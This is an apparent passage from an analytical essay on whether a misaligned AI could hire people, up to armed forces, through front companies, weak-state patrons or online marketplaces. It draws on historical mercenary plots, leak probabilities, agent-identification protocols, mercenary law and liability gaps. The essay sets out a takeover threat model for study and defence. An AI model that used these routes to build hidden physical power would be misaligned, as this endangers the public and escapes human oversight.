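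Bank records were more useful after the arrests. They showed an £80,000 payment into the account of Mann's company a few days before the flight. Investigators also traced money to Mark Thatcher, the former British prime minister's son, who pleaded guilty in South Africa to helping finance the plot and paid a fine of three million rand.

### The boats in Venezuela, 2020

Operation Gideon was an attempt to remove Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with a few dozen men in two boats. Its organizers were Jordan Goudreau, a former member of the US Army's special forces who ran a small security company in Florida, and Cliver Alcalá, a retired Venezuelan general living in Colombia. The recruits were mostly deserters from Maduro's forces who wanted him gone, so they are a weaker example of hired labor than the men on the plane were. The organizers had promised them money but never paid it.

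Alcalá revealed the plan almost at once. Goodman reported in an Associated Press investigation that Alcalá told Colombia's intelligence agency about it in June 2019, asked for help and claimed that Goudreau had worked for the CIA. The Colombians checked with the CIA, learned that this was false and told Alcalá to stop talking about an invasion or leave the country.

Ephraim Mattos, a former US Navy SEAL, spent two weeks at the training camps teaching the recruits first aid. He found them sleeping on floors and training with broomsticks instead of rifles. The recruits gave him a three-page list of supplies, including 320 rifles and $1 million in cash, which he later passed to Goodman. The file's metadata named Goudreau as its creator. Anchorage Daily News' *How an ex-Green Beret and a defecting general planned to capture Venezuela's* (2020) mentions a video of Goudreau with the recruits that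 leaked onto social media.

In early March 2020 the Venezuelans arrested a recruit who had crossed the border. Soon after, Colombian police stopped a truck carrying 26 rifles, night vision goggles, helmets and other equipment worth about $150,000. Some of the helmets came from a company in Miami that Goudreau had visited. Later that month Alcalá publicly said the weapons were his, then surrendered to face drug charges in the United States. A senior Venezuelan official boasted that the government had infiltrated the group so thoroughly that it had paid for some of the meetings.

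Goodman's article appeared on 1 May, hours before the boats left Colombia. The men went anyway. They knew about many of the leaks but believed the Venezuelan government still didn't know when and where they would land.

The landing in Venezuela was probably betrayed in advance. In the Miami Herald's *Venezuelan insurgent describes how betrayal in ranks produced failure, summary executions*, a rebel officer who calls himself Cacique says five companions sold the landing coordinates for a reward about 48 hours beforehand. Soldiers were waiting when the first boat arrived with 11 men before dawn on 3 May. The government at first reported eight deaths, according to Goodman and Smith (2020), but the Miami Herald later put the figure at six. The government said the men died in a gunfight, while an opposition lawmaker, citing police forensic reports, said soldiers captured them alive and then shot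 them.

The second boat lost an engine and nearly ran out of fuel. Venezuelan forces eventually captured 47 Venezuelans and two Americans from the two boats, and four men escaped. Goudreau had stayed in the United States. ABC News' *Feds arrest ex-US Green Beret in connection to failed 2020 raid* reports that American officials arrested him four years later on charges that included smuggling goods abroad.

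### How the risk grows with the number of people

Suppose that N people know what an operation is for, and that each independently has a chance q of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is (1 − q)^N, so the chance of exposure is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

| Chance per person (q) | 3 people | 20 people | 70 people | 500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% | 7% | 39% |
| 1% | 3% | 18% | 50% | 99% |
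| 5% | 14% | 64% | 97% | almost 100% |

At q = 1 percent, three caretakers in a server building would probably keep the secret, a force the size of Mann's would have an even chance of keeping it, and five hundred people would almost certainly fail to keep it.

N should also include people who heard about the plan and said no. If a recruiter has to approach four people to hire one, hiring 70 leaves 210 others who know something about the plan and have no stake in its success. If each of the 280 has a 1 percent chance of exposing the plan, the chance that at least one of them does rises to 94 percent. This estimate is too high if the recruiter told those who refused very little, but some of them will have heard enough to worry.

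The assumption of independence is unrealistic because people in the same plot share grievances and talk to each other. The two recruits in South Africa confided in the same man. The five who sold the landing coordinates acted as a group. If leaks cluster like this, some plots have several and others have none, so the formula overestimates the chance of at least one leak.

To see how large the error can be, suppose that half of all operations are happy ones in which nobody leaks, and half are unhappy ones in which each person has a 2 percent chance of leaking. The average chance of leaking is still 1 percent, but the chance of exposure falls from 50 to 38 percent for 70 people, and from 99 to 50 percent for 500. A very large group could therefore stay secret more often than the table implies if its members were all loyal for the same reason.

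Other simplifications make the formula's answer too low. The formula leaves out dealers, neighbors and border officers. It also assumes that q stays the same as the group grows, although a payer who needs 500 people quickly can't be as choosy as one who needs three. For hired strangers, these simplifications may well matter more than the clustering, but nobody has the data to settle the question.

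### Grimes's estimate

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to measure how often people expose secrets. His purpose was to test whether scientists could have faked the Moon landings or hidden a cure for cancer. If p is the chance that one person leaks in a year, his formula for the chance of exposure within t years, with a constant number of people, is

L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

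Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which officials left men with syphilis untreated. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. For the surveillance program, which involved 30,000 people over six years, this gives a p of about 4 in a million. The FBI case gives a rate 60 times higher. Grimes used the lowest figure to be generous to the conspirators.

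At that rate, 70 people would have a 0.03 percent chance of exposure in a year, compared with 50 percent in the table above. Even at the FBI rate, the chance would be under 2 percent. Grimes's estimate therefore implies that Mann's recruits were very unlikely to expose him.

There are good reasons not to apply the estimate to them. The 30,000 people are the agency's entire staff, and most of them probably knew nothing about the program. If only 300 knew, the same calculation gives a rate 100 times higher. Grimes acknowledges that he deliberately inflated the numbers. He also notes a bias in the other direction, because he could study only secrets that came out, and including those that people kept would lower the average.

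The formula also has a mathematical flaw. Grimes uses the term in square brackets as the average number of leaks per year, but it is actually the chance of at least one leak in a year, so it can't exceed 1. This limits any group's chance of exposure in its first year to 63 percent, even if the group has ten million members. It is also why all of Grimes's estimates for the largest conspiracies are a little over three years. The flaw makes almost no difference for small groups with very low leak rates.

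The more serious problem with applying Grimes's work to hired groups is that he studied government employees, who have careers and pensions to lose, and many of whom believe in the work. *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, a 2022 philosophy paper, discusses Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members lose little and gain a lot by leaving. The paper cites Edward Snowden, who exposed the surveillance program even though he had a lot to lose. A stranger hired for a few months has much less to lose, and may be able to sell what he knows.

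In the Equatorial Guinea plot, two of about 85 alleged recruits (2.4 percent) talked to Smith. In Venezuela, if Cacique is right, five of just under 60 men (about 8 percent) sold the location of the landing site. Two failed plots are a poor sample, and they make leaks look too common, for the same reason as in Grimes's study. But even if the true rate for hired strangers were a hundredth of these figures, it would still be far above 4 in a million.

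The timing of the leaks also differs. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, which applies the same model to the pandemic, Grimes describes leaking as memoryless, so a given group is as likely to leak on one day as on any other. The sale of the landing site came two days before the landing. Information about an attack is most valuable to the target just before the attack, when recruits also have the most reason to be afraid.

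### People who don't know the plan

Workers can't reveal a purpose they don't know. If only ten of Mann's 70 men had known about the coup, and each had a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance of exposure would have been about 10 percent instead of 50. Some of the men may really have believed they were going to guard a mine.

Men who agreed only to guard a mine have to be told before they attack a presidential palace, and they can then refuse or report the plan. They also can't rehearse an attack they haven't heard about. This is less of a problem when hiring someone to maintain servers, because the work is the same whether or not he knows who benefits from it.

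Unwitting workers can still help an investigator. Someone who thinks the job is legal has no reason to hide the employer's name, the travel dates or the other passengers, and will probably tell his family all of this. These details aren't suspicious on their own, but they become useful once the police have a reason to ask.

### Identifying AI agents and their owners

A bank's identity checks establish who owns an account, so if an AI agent spends the money, the bank may see only the person or company that owns the card. The workers may know even less, since RentAHuman put the label "human" on jobs that software had posted.

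Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make agents easier to identify. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, has users sign a digital "mandate" that sets out what an agent may buy, which leaves a record connecting each purchase to the person who authorized it. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced the following month, has approved agents sign their requests cryptographically so that online shops can distinguish them from other bots. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2025 that agents carry identifiers linked to a person or company responsible for what they do. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how companies should identify the agents they use and control what those agents can do.

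Google and Visa designed their systems mainly so that shops and banks can trust a payment, but the records those systems keep could also help an investigator find an agent's owner. Marketplaces where people are hired could go further by requiring a verified owner for every account that posts jobs through software, and by telling applicants that a program is doing the hiring. The worker wouldn't have to know the owner's name as long as the site could give it to the police.

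Both payment systems are voluntary, so they protect only the businesses that adopt them. They also establish who authorized an agent, but not what the agent is trying to do. A misaligned AI working inside a company would have genuine credentials. An investigator could use them to identify the company, but someone there would still have to notice that it was paying rent on a building no one had requested.

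### Noticing in time

Both plots leaked months before anyone stopped them. Symons (2004), a statement to parliament by a British Foreign Office minister, explains why Britain did so little about the first. On 29 January 2004 the Foreign Office received an intelligence report about a possible coup in Equatorial Guinea. Officials asked two other governments that had the report whether they believed it, and neither was sure. They also approached a man once connected with a British military company, and he said he knew nothing. Britain then changed its travel advice and reviewed its plans for helping British citizens in a crisis.

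Britain did not warn Obiang. The government that supplied the report had forbidden Britain to pass it on, and Symons says the evidence was also too weak. Rumors of coups in Equatorial Guinea were common, and no coup had followed one from the previous October. Symons also argues that the press reports made a successful coup less likely. This was a reasonable guess, but the plotters had already decided to carry on despite the leaks.

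Some of those who noticed may not have wanted to act. Steyl, one of the plotters, says South Africa chose to "watch and wait" until shortly before the flight, and that the plotters thought several governments would be glad if they succeeded. He had an interest in saying so. But in general, a warning does little good if it reaches someone who likes the plan or has nothing to gain from stopping it.

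If each leak independently has a chance r of leading someone to act in time, the exposure formula becomes 1 − (1 − qr)^N, which gives the chance of stopping the operation. With q at 1 percent and r at 20 percent, a group of 70 has a 13 percent chance of being stopped, down from 50 percent if every leak led to timely action. For a group of 500, the chance is 63 percent. Getting more of the existing warnings to someone who will act on them can therefore help as much as getting more people to report.

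Authorities also delay on purpose, to collect evidence or catch more people. The Venezuelan government said it had known about Gideon for months, and it met the first boat on the beach. In a filing to the Constitutional Court of South Africa, the men arrested in Harare alleged that South Africa had known they were leaving and helped Zimbabwe set a trap.

Waiting to act is dangerous if the date of an operation is uncertain. According to the indictment in Equatorial Guinea, Mann's men first set out on 17 February 2004, 19 days after Britain received its report. They got as far as Zambia, where their aircraft broke down. The indictment is unreliable on dates, but Steyl also mentions several postponements. If the indictment's account is right, the breakdown gave the authorities another 19 days to act.

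## Why large hired forces have needed a state

Executive Outcomes was working for Sierra Leone's government when it flew helicopter gunships into the country in 1995, and nobody arrested its men. In 2004, Simon Mann planned to fly recruits to another country to overthrow its government, but airport security staff in Harare arrested them before they had loaded any rifles. Many men in both groups had served in the same South African battalion, so military skill doesn't explain why only Mann's were arrested.

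### What a state gives a hired force

A government that hires a force can let it use army camps, airfields and public roads. It can supply weapons from its own stocks or sign the papers for buying them abroad, since arms exporters usually need a license from their own government and a certificate naming the government that will use the weapons. It can also open its borders and airspace to the force. A government can do all this easily, but a private payer would have to break or evade the law to get most of it.

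Legal cover may be the hardest of these to replace. A man guarding a mine with a rifle is probably a criminal unless the government has authorized him. A state can also shelter people after the job. The men Poland accuses of blowing up railway track in November 2025 fled to Belarus. Wagner had all of these advantages, and state money to pay its wages, but it lost its heavy weapons within weeks of its mutiny.

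A small group can manage without most of what a state provides to a large force. Three caretakers need only a lease, and a dozen armed guards can work for a licensed security company. But a camp for a thousand armed people needs a government that approves of it or can't remove it.

A state can also punish people who leave. The philosopher Chiara Cordelli (2023) argues in *The wrong of mercenarism* that no private contract can give an employer this power. On her account, a promise gives someone else the right to decide what you will do. Soldiers give the state the right to decide whether they stay when death is almost certain, and American military law allows severe punishment, including execution, for those who refuse. Cordelli thinks a private contract can't transfer that right, for much the same reason that nobody can validly promise to become a slave. A mercenary who runs therefore does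 the employer no wrong, just as a logger who accepted a dangerous job does the employer no wrong by running when a tree starts to fall.

This claim concerns what people owe each other and doesn't predict what they will do. Some of the attackers at Khasham, for example, kept advancing under fire. But a payer without courts or military police has no lawful way to hold people who want to leave. Wagner reportedly executed some of its own deserters, which it could do because the Russian state tolerated it. Cordelli makes an exception for very weak or failing states, which may be unable to keep a public army.

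### How states took control of private violence

States have not always objected to private armies. Janice Thomson's *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994) describes six centuries in which rulers bought soldiers abroad much as they bought other goods. When the Swedish king Gustavus Adolphus died in 1632, less than a tenth of his army was Swedish. Governments also licensed privately owned ships, called privateers, to attack an enemy's trade, and gave trading companies the right to make war.

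Rulers liked these arrangements partly because they could deny responsibility. Advisers to James I of England told him that he could blame the company that had founded the new colony in Virginia if Spain complained, and claim the colony for himself if it succeeded.

But other governments did not always accept the denial. In 1793 France's minister in Charleston hired Americans as privateers to attack British ships. Britain protested, and President Washington's government feared its own citizens would drag the country into the war. Prosecutors charged one of the privateers, Gideon Henfield, but the jury acquitted him and the popular press applauded the verdict.

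Congress responded with the Neutrality Act of 1794. It prohibited people in the United States from enlisting others for a foreign state, with a few exceptions, and from launching military expeditions against countries at peace with the United States. Citizens could still go abroad and enlist there. Other countries passed similar laws, and by 1938, 49 countries had permanent restrictions on foreign military service. According to Thomson, a state last raised an army of foreigners in 1854, when Britain hired 16,500 Germans, Italians and Swiss for the Crimean War, which ended before any of them fought.

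Thomson concludes that governments passed these laws mainly to gain control over their own citizens, and that neutrality gave them an acceptable reason for doing so. If governments had passed the laws to stay out of other people's wars, the laws should have appeared when a war was under way nearby. Thomson tests this on Latin America, where only 2 of the 20 countries passed theirs during a war in the region. Counting wars that began or ended within a year or two raises the total to 5.

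Sarah Percy puts more weight on morality. In *Mercenaries* (2007), a history of the subject, she argues that a norm, or shared belief about what is acceptable, has restricted states' use of private force since the Middle Ages. People objected to mercenaries for using force outside any legitimate authority and for fighting for money instead of a common cause.

The evidence for a strong moral norm against mercenaries is disputed. *Challenging the Strength of the Anti-Mercenary Norm* (2018) examines government records from the Napoleonic Wars to 1840, the Crimean War and the wars of decolonization, and finds that policymakers were mostly indifferent to mercenaries. *The anti-mercenary norm and the market for combat force* (Petersohn, 2021) reports that trade in combat services has grown since 2013, even though nobody has revised the norm.

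Thomson's explanation fits the timing of the laws better, and the recent market suggests that moral disapproval alone doesn't stop a government that wants to hire, though it can make hiring politically harder. Under both accounts, states would have reason to oppose a private army that answers to no government, which is the case that matters most here. Such an army would threaten their control of violence and be the clearest example of force outside legitimate authority.

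### The East India Company's army

The strongest counterexample is the English East India Company, a trading business that built one of the largest armies in the world. The National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company* puts the army at 250,000 men by the early nineteenth century. The company's directors were in London, months away by sea from the soldiers they paid. Most of those soldiers were Indians who had no obvious reason to be loyal to English shareholders.

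The Company had a state's backing from its foundation in 1600. Its royal charter allowed the merchants to associate, trade abroad, own property, sue and enforce contracts. It also gave the Company authority over its employees overseas and served as a warning to foreign rulers that the Crown might retaliate if they harmed those employees. A new charter in 1661 allowed the Company to build forts, export munitions from England and make war on non-Christian rulers. The Royal Navy helped enforce the Company's monopoly by seizing competitors' ships.

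Even with these powers, the Company was at first no match for a working state. In 1688, after almost ninety years in business, it interfered with the shipping of the Mughal Empire, which then ruled much of India. The Mughals seized its trading posts, imprisoned its staff and attacked Bombay. Thomson recounts that the Company had to accept humiliating terms and pay a large fine.

The Company began to expand its forces in the 1740s, as Britain and France fought over India and the Mughal Empire broke up. In 1757 it overthrew the ruler of Bengal at the Battle of Plassey with the help of two of his own generals, who kept their large armies out of the fighting. At Buxar in 1764, about 7,000 Company troops defeated an army of nearly 40,000. The following year the weakened emperor gave the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal, India's richest province.

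That right let the Company pay soldiers from taxes, and the soldiers conquered more land to tax. Figures in *Indian Army*, an encyclopedia entry, imply that the Company's three regional armies grew from about 18,000 men in 1763 to 154,500 in 1805. NIOS, an Indian educational institute, gives about 200,000 for 1824, so the force probably reached 250,000 after the date the museum gives.

Local allies helped the Company throughout. It joined with the Marathas, a confederacy in western and central India, to defeat the state of Mysore, and then fought the Marathas. Indian princes under its supervision supplied troops for many campaigns. Recruits joined for good pay, pensions, land grants and the respect given to soldiers. The Crown also lent whole regiments, beginning with the 39th Foot in the 1750s, and the Company usually paid for them.

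The Company took 165 years to gain its tax revenue and another 40 to build an army of 150,000. Raising such a force need not take that long, because for most of that time the directors weren't trying to raise one. The army's fast growth took roughly sixty years, from the 1740s to 1805. A payer that wanted an army from the beginning might raise one faster.

A charter alone wasn't enough to raise a large hired force. The Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in what is now Canada, received similar powers in 1670, but it staffed its forts with tailors, masons and blacksmiths, and the only mercenary force it ever raised had a hundred men. It needed fewer soldiers, but it also had no rich province to tax to pay for them.

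The East India Company shows that a large hired force can begin under a commercial employer, but it is much weaker evidence that such a force can stay separate from a state. Bérubé (2020), in *The East India Company, British Fiscal-Militarism and Violence in India, 1765-1788*, notes that the right to collect taxes also burdened the Company with the judicial and military duties of a territorial empire. By the time it had a quarter of a million soldiers, it was governing much of India. In 1857 many of those soldiers mutinied. Britain eventually defeated them, and the Crown took over the government and what remained of the army.

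### Sandline in Papua New Guinea

A government's invitation may not be enough for a hired force to operate if the government's own army objects. In 1989 rebels on the island of Bougainville forced the closure of a large copper mine, and by 1996 Papua New Guinea's army had repeatedly failed to defeat them. On 31 January 1997 the government secretly signed a $36 million contract with Sandline International, a British company, to defeat the rebels and reopen the mine. The government paid half in advance.

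Sandline soon had an 80-man team in the capital, according to *Mercenaries win pounds 20m for failed mission* (Lashmar, 1998). The price works out at $450,000 per man, well above the highest yearly wage used earlier, although it also covered equipment.

An Australian journalist revealed the deal on 18 February. Four days later the army's commander, Jerry Singirok, began planning to stop it. In March a special forces unit he had created detained Sandline's men and its head, Tim Spicer, for deportation. Singirok then went on national radio to announce what he had done and demand the resignation of the prime minister, Julius Chan. Chan dismissed him that night. Riots broke out in the capital, and Chan stood aside during an inquiry. He returned a few months later but lost the 1997 election.

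Singirok says he acted out of conscience. Devpolicy's *A matter of conscience?* (2023), a critical review of his autobiography, points out that he had helped arrange the deal and turned against it only after it became public. He was losing control of his army to the foreigners, suspected that politicians were profiting from the contract, and had himself taken money from another arms supplier. In a reply published with the review, Singirok says that politicians imposed the deal on him and that raising a mercenary force was unlawful.

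The 80 hired specialists could do little against the army they had come to help, because they depended on it for bases and most of the ground troops. A payer can make a deal with a president or minister and still not have the cooperation of the state's armed forces.

Sandline did get its money, though the next government refused to pay the other half, arguing that the contract had been illegal and unconstitutional. In October 1998 three retired appeal judges ruled that the contract was valid under international law, whatever Papua New Guinea's own laws said. They awarded Sandline more than $30 million, including interest and costs. Sandline could bring this claim because it was a company, with its own legal existence.

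### What mercenary law leaves out

Article 47 of Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the oldest of three international texts on hired fighters. It denies mercenaries the right to be treated as combatants or prisoners of war, so a captor can prosecute them simply for fighting, but it does not ban hiring them.

To count as a mercenary under Article 47, a person must meet all six parts of the definition:

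1. Someone recruited them specifically to fight in an armed conflict.
2. They actually take a direct part in the fighting.
3. They fight mainly for private gain, and have a promise of much more pay than similar soldiers in the army they are helping.
4. They are neither citizens of a country in the conflict nor residents of territory that one of the sides controls.
5. They do not belong to the armed forces of any side.
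6. No outside state has sent them on official duty as members of its own armed forces.

The definition is easy to escape. Russians who fought for Wagner in Ukraine do not meet the fourth part, because Russia is a party to the war. A client can get around the fifth by enlisting its hired men in its army. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that someone fought mainly for money. The Protocol applies only to wars between states and some wars of national liberation, so it excludes most civil wars, including Sierra Leone's.

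A 1989 United Nations convention goes further by making it a crime to recruit, use, finance or train mercenaries. It also covers people hired to overthrow a government outside an armed conflict, as Mann's men were. But it keeps much of the older definition, including the motive of private gain, and binds only the states that have joined, which include none of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council.

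The Montreux Document of 2008 accepts that private military and security companies exist, restates the law that already applies to them in war, and recommends good practices such as licensing and vetting. More than fifty states support it, but it creates no new legal obligations. It is written mainly for governments that hire, host or license companies, so it barely covers a private client recruiting individuals online.

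Scholars also disagree about why the law on mercenaries is so weak. Fotherby (2009) traces the weakness to decolonization, when African states pushed for a ban because mercenaries had fought against their independence, but deference to powerful European states left the ban fatally flawed. In *Mercenaries* (2007), Percy attributes it to the norm itself, arguing that states wrote motives and foreignness into the law because they wanted a definition that captured what they found wrong with mercenaries. Both explanations could be partly right, since governments that disliked mercenaries may still have been content with a rule that did not affect their own contractors.

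These gaps would give an AI's hired force only limited help, because a guard who isn't legally a mercenary still needs a weapons license and is still subject to ordinary laws on murder, kidnapping and arms trafficking. International law on mercenaries matters most to fighters whom a government already protects from those other laws.

### An AI cannot sign for itself

An AI has no legal personality, so it cannot own property, make contracts or appear in court. When an AI agent hires a worker online, the worker's contract must therefore be with someone else. JURIST lists the agent's developer, the marketplace and the company that owns the account as candidates, and finds no settled answer.

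For a larger operation, a misaligned AI would need a person or company to act as its front from the start. Landlords, arms dealers and governments want a signature from someone they can sue, and banks have to identify their customers. The East India Company's merchants needed a charter for some of the same reasons.

A company might eventually need very few people. In 1986 the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back all its own shares. He argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this and that outsiders would hardly notice. Actual company laws do pose some obstacles. Britain, for example, requires every company to have at least one human director. That director might only sign papers, but could still refuse, confess or take control of the company, much like the human ally in Karnofsky's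 scenario.

### Who is guilty when an AI hires people for a crime

Krook examines how English criminal law would treat an AI that organizes a crime through hired workers. Under the innocent-agent principle, a person who uses an unwitting helper to commit a crime is guilty as if they had done it themselves, as Saunders was with the poisoned apple. When the planner is an AI, there is no person the law can hold guilty in this way.

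He considers four possible defendants in each of five scenarios. The AI is never liable, and the table shows his conclusions about the others.

| Scenario | User | Developer | Hired worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime while pursuing a lawful instruction | No | No | If they knew |
| The user orders a crime | Yes | Possibly, if negligent | If they knew |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | If they knew |
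| Several users instruct the agent | Depends on intent | Unlikely | If they knew |
| Agents direct other agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | If they knew |

Of the 20 outcomes Krook counts, someone is clearly liable in 1, liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in 10, and the party escapes liability in 9. He calls this a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody is held responsible. The count overstates the gap, because in five of the nine the party is the AI itself. A more useful test is whether each scenario leaves anyone to prosecute. In the first scenario, which is the closest to a misaligned AI, the only possible defendant is a worker who knew about the crime.

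That gap is serious for errands, where workers may not know what they are helping to do. It is much smaller for an armed force, whose members would know, so existing law can convict them without convicting whoever paid them.

Krook rejects the idea of punishing the AI. A user could open a new session and repeat the crime, while a penalty on the whole model would affect every other copy. He prefers to hold people and companies responsible, and suggests several reforms:

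- Users could be liable for agents they release, as British law makes the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for the harm it does.
- Deliberately bypassing a model's safeguards could become a crime.
- Courts could infer a developer's state of mind from its systems and policies, as Australian law allows for corporations, and developers could face strict liability for risks to society as a whole.
- Hired workers, whom Krook calls taskers, could owe a duty to take reasonable care when an AI gives them suspicious instructions.

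He also proposes strict liability for users and taskers where the risks are common knowledge. Strict liability means a court can convict without proving intent or carelessness. It is attractive because it would give people a strong reason to refuse strange jobs.

Applied to taskers, the proposal conflicts with a rule that Krook himself cites. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), an English court held that nobody can be guilty of helping with a crime without knowing the essential facts that make it one, and the House of Lords later approved this twice. Parliament could change the rule, but the rule has a good purpose, because a courier who delivers a sealed parcel can't be expected to know that it is one of twenty pieces of a plot.

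Workers may not know they are dealing with an AI. RentAHuman has labeled jobs posted by software "human," so strict liability would punish workers who believed the label. It could also deter witnesses from coming forward, because someone who realizes that last week's errand was part of a crime is more likely to call the police if the call won't lead to their own conviction.

A duty of reasonable care avoids much of this. Krook's example is a tasker who agrees to receive a huge transfer of money without asking why. Most people would see the danger in that, but very few would see it in a request to photograph a shop. English law can also treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so people who avoid asking questions don't automatically escape liability.

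### The patrons an AI would need

A misaligned AI could probably hire a few guards for a server building by using an ordinary company as its front. To hire thousands of armed people, it would need the cooperation of whoever controls the land where they live.

A strong state could provide everything a force requires, but it would have little reason to let someone else command one on its territory. It could take the AI's money, inspect the camps and end the arrangement whenever it liked. A state that wanted such a force for its own purposes might welcome the AI as a source of funds or advice, but the force would serve the AI only as long as the AI and the state wanted the same thing. Wagner's leaders likewise kept control of their force only while their aims were compatible with the Kremlin's.

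A weak state is a more realistic partner because a private budget buys much more there. Papua New Guinea's commander doubted that his government could find $36 million for Sandline, while an AI with $100 million could pay for nearly three such contracts. A company acting for the AI could offer to pay for soldiers on behalf of a government facing a rebellion, as a mining group was able to do in Sierra Leone. The government could be the official client, and the soldiers would have permits, an airfield and a lawful reason to be armed.

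Such a government is unreliable because of the same weakness that makes it willing. Sierra Leone's rulers lost power within months of Executive Outcomes' departure, and Papua New Guinea's army expelled Sandline before the company began fighting. An AI's company would have to satisfy army officers as well as ministers, and would have to do this again whenever a coup or election replaced them.

If a state is small enough, hired men can take it over themselves. Thomson describes how the French mercenary Bob Denard overthrew one president of the Comoros, an island country off East Africa, in 1975 and his successor three years later. Denard became defense minister, head of the army and chief of police, but had to resign when other African states threatened a boycott. He kept control of the presidential guard until 1989, however. Although he had captured the government with a small band of men,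 he relied on a foreign state, South Africa, to fund the guard, and he lost control of it when France forced him out.

An armed group that holds territory, such as the RSF in Sudan, could also provide land and some protection. But it could not give the AI's fighters much legal cover abroad, and the group's enemies would have a reason to attack them. The AI also could not easily tax a province of its own, as the East India Company did. The Company expanded while an empire was collapsing around it, and it had the British Crown's support. An AI that collected taxes today would be governing openly, and neighboring states would want to know who was in charge.

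The early warning sign of such an arrangement would be a company offering to pay for a poor government's soldiers without an obvious commercial reason, such as a mine to protect.

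## What changes when the payer is an AI

Nearly all the payers in the historical record were people or governments. An AI would face many of the same problems, because a guard who is under fire, waiting for late wages or standing next to valuable servers has the same reasons to run or steal no matter who pays him. Other problems come from the payer's own limits, which are different for an AI. The table compares an AI with a human who also hires strangers from a distance.

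| Factor | Distant human payer | AI payer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | A few managers who check now and then | Many copies that could watch every worker all day |
| Persuasion | As good as the recruiter | Better than experts in short text conversations |
| Meeting in person | Possible when it matters | Only through someone else |
| Reputation | Often anonymous, but may have friends or an organization to vouch for them | No personal history that a worker can check |
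| Punishment | Associates, or a state | Other hired people, for anything physical |
| Survival | Can flee, but an arrest usually ends the operation | Copies can survive a raid, but each one needs hardware and power |

### Watching every worker

A supervisor who watched one guard all day would cost about as much as the guard, so human employers have each supervisor oversee many workers. Software supervisors could be much cheaper. Even a tiny share of the copies Karnofsky describes could be enough for an AI to assign one to each worker, where it would watch through a phone camera and answer questions immediately.

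Watching through a camera would help an AI direct unwitting workers, who can't correct bad instructions. The AI could see, for example, that a loading dock's gate is too narrow for the truck.

Supervision would also let the payer reward effort instead of results. In the earlier example of Fahn and Hadjer's model (a success worth D = 100 and an effort-cost parameter of k = 125), a state that sees only results settles for a 40 percent chance of success and keeps 20 on average. If it could see effort, it would ask for an effort level of D/k = 0.8 and pay the company's cost, ke²/2 = 40. The chance of success would double to 80 percent, and the state would keep 80 − 40 = 40 on average.

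The AI's promise to pay would also become more credible, because the AI would owe less after each job and lose more if the relationship ended. The lowest δ (the weight on the next period) at which the AI would keep the promise falls from about 0.71 to 0.5.

This calculation assumes that monitoring has no drawbacks and that effort is visible. The AI can see whether a caretaker has replaced a fan, but it would not find out whether a guard will stay at the gate during an attack until the attack happened. The guard can also take off his camera. Recording workers all day creates evidence, some of it on phones that the workers own.

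Public evidence suggests that AI systems are not yet good managers. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) compares watching Anthropic's Claude run a small store to watching a child run a lemonade stand. But Binder expects this clumsiness to be temporary, and newer models have come out since.

### The tenfold estimate

The most ambitious claim about AI supervision comes from Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, who work at the research organization Forethought. They estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots take over any more of the work. Workers would wear cameras and microphones, and the AI would coach each of them in real time and reorganize whole factories around what it learned. The estimate multiplies three factors:

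| Factor | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organizations | about 3 times | The top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | about 2 times | People whose office jobs AI has taken over move into physical work |

The product is 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. They call their work a rough research note and say they are unsure of its methods and conclusions.

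The estimates for the first two factors vary widely. In one study, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, or about one in 740 if performance follows a bell curve, produced 1.6 times the average, and in another 1.9 times. For firms two standard deviations above the mean, the figure was between 1.7 and 3.7 times the average. If the last factor stays at 2, the product of all three is between about 5 and 14.

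The bell curve is open to dispute. If a few workers are many times better than everyone else, as happens when people measure profits instead of items produced, the estimate is too low. But studies of manual work generally find that output varies much less than that. The estimate could also be too high, because even perfect coaching might not turn an average bricklayer into the best of 740.

Equipment is a more serious obstacle. Chemical plants and metal smelters often run day and night already, and a better operator can't put much more through the same furnace. Output could rise further in factories with idle shifts, or in repair work, where skill matters more than machinery. An economy could also switch to products worth more per ton of material, such as robots instead of cars. But making ten times as much of the same goods would require much more equipment.

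All of this concerns an economy in which people cooperate openly, with firms reorganizing, millions of people changing jobs, and workers agreeing to wear the cameras. A misaligned AI hiring in secret would gain much less. A team of three caretakers has hardly any organization to improve, and doubling each caretaker's productivity wouldn't let the AI dismiss one if the building still needs somebody on call every night. More people looking for manual work might push wages down, which would help any employer, though Davidson and Hadshar are unsure which way wages would move.

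Workers may also dislike the arrangement. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee), the journalist Timothy B. Lee discusses a society where an AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out. He thinks this will be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but doubts that people would put up with it.

### Persuading people to take the job

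An AI might talk people into work that they would refuse from a human recruiter. The best evidence of how well AI can persuade people to act comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Participants in the online study received a £1 bonus, which they could keep or give in part to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding, each had a text conversation, typically ten minutes long, with a professional fundraiser or with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

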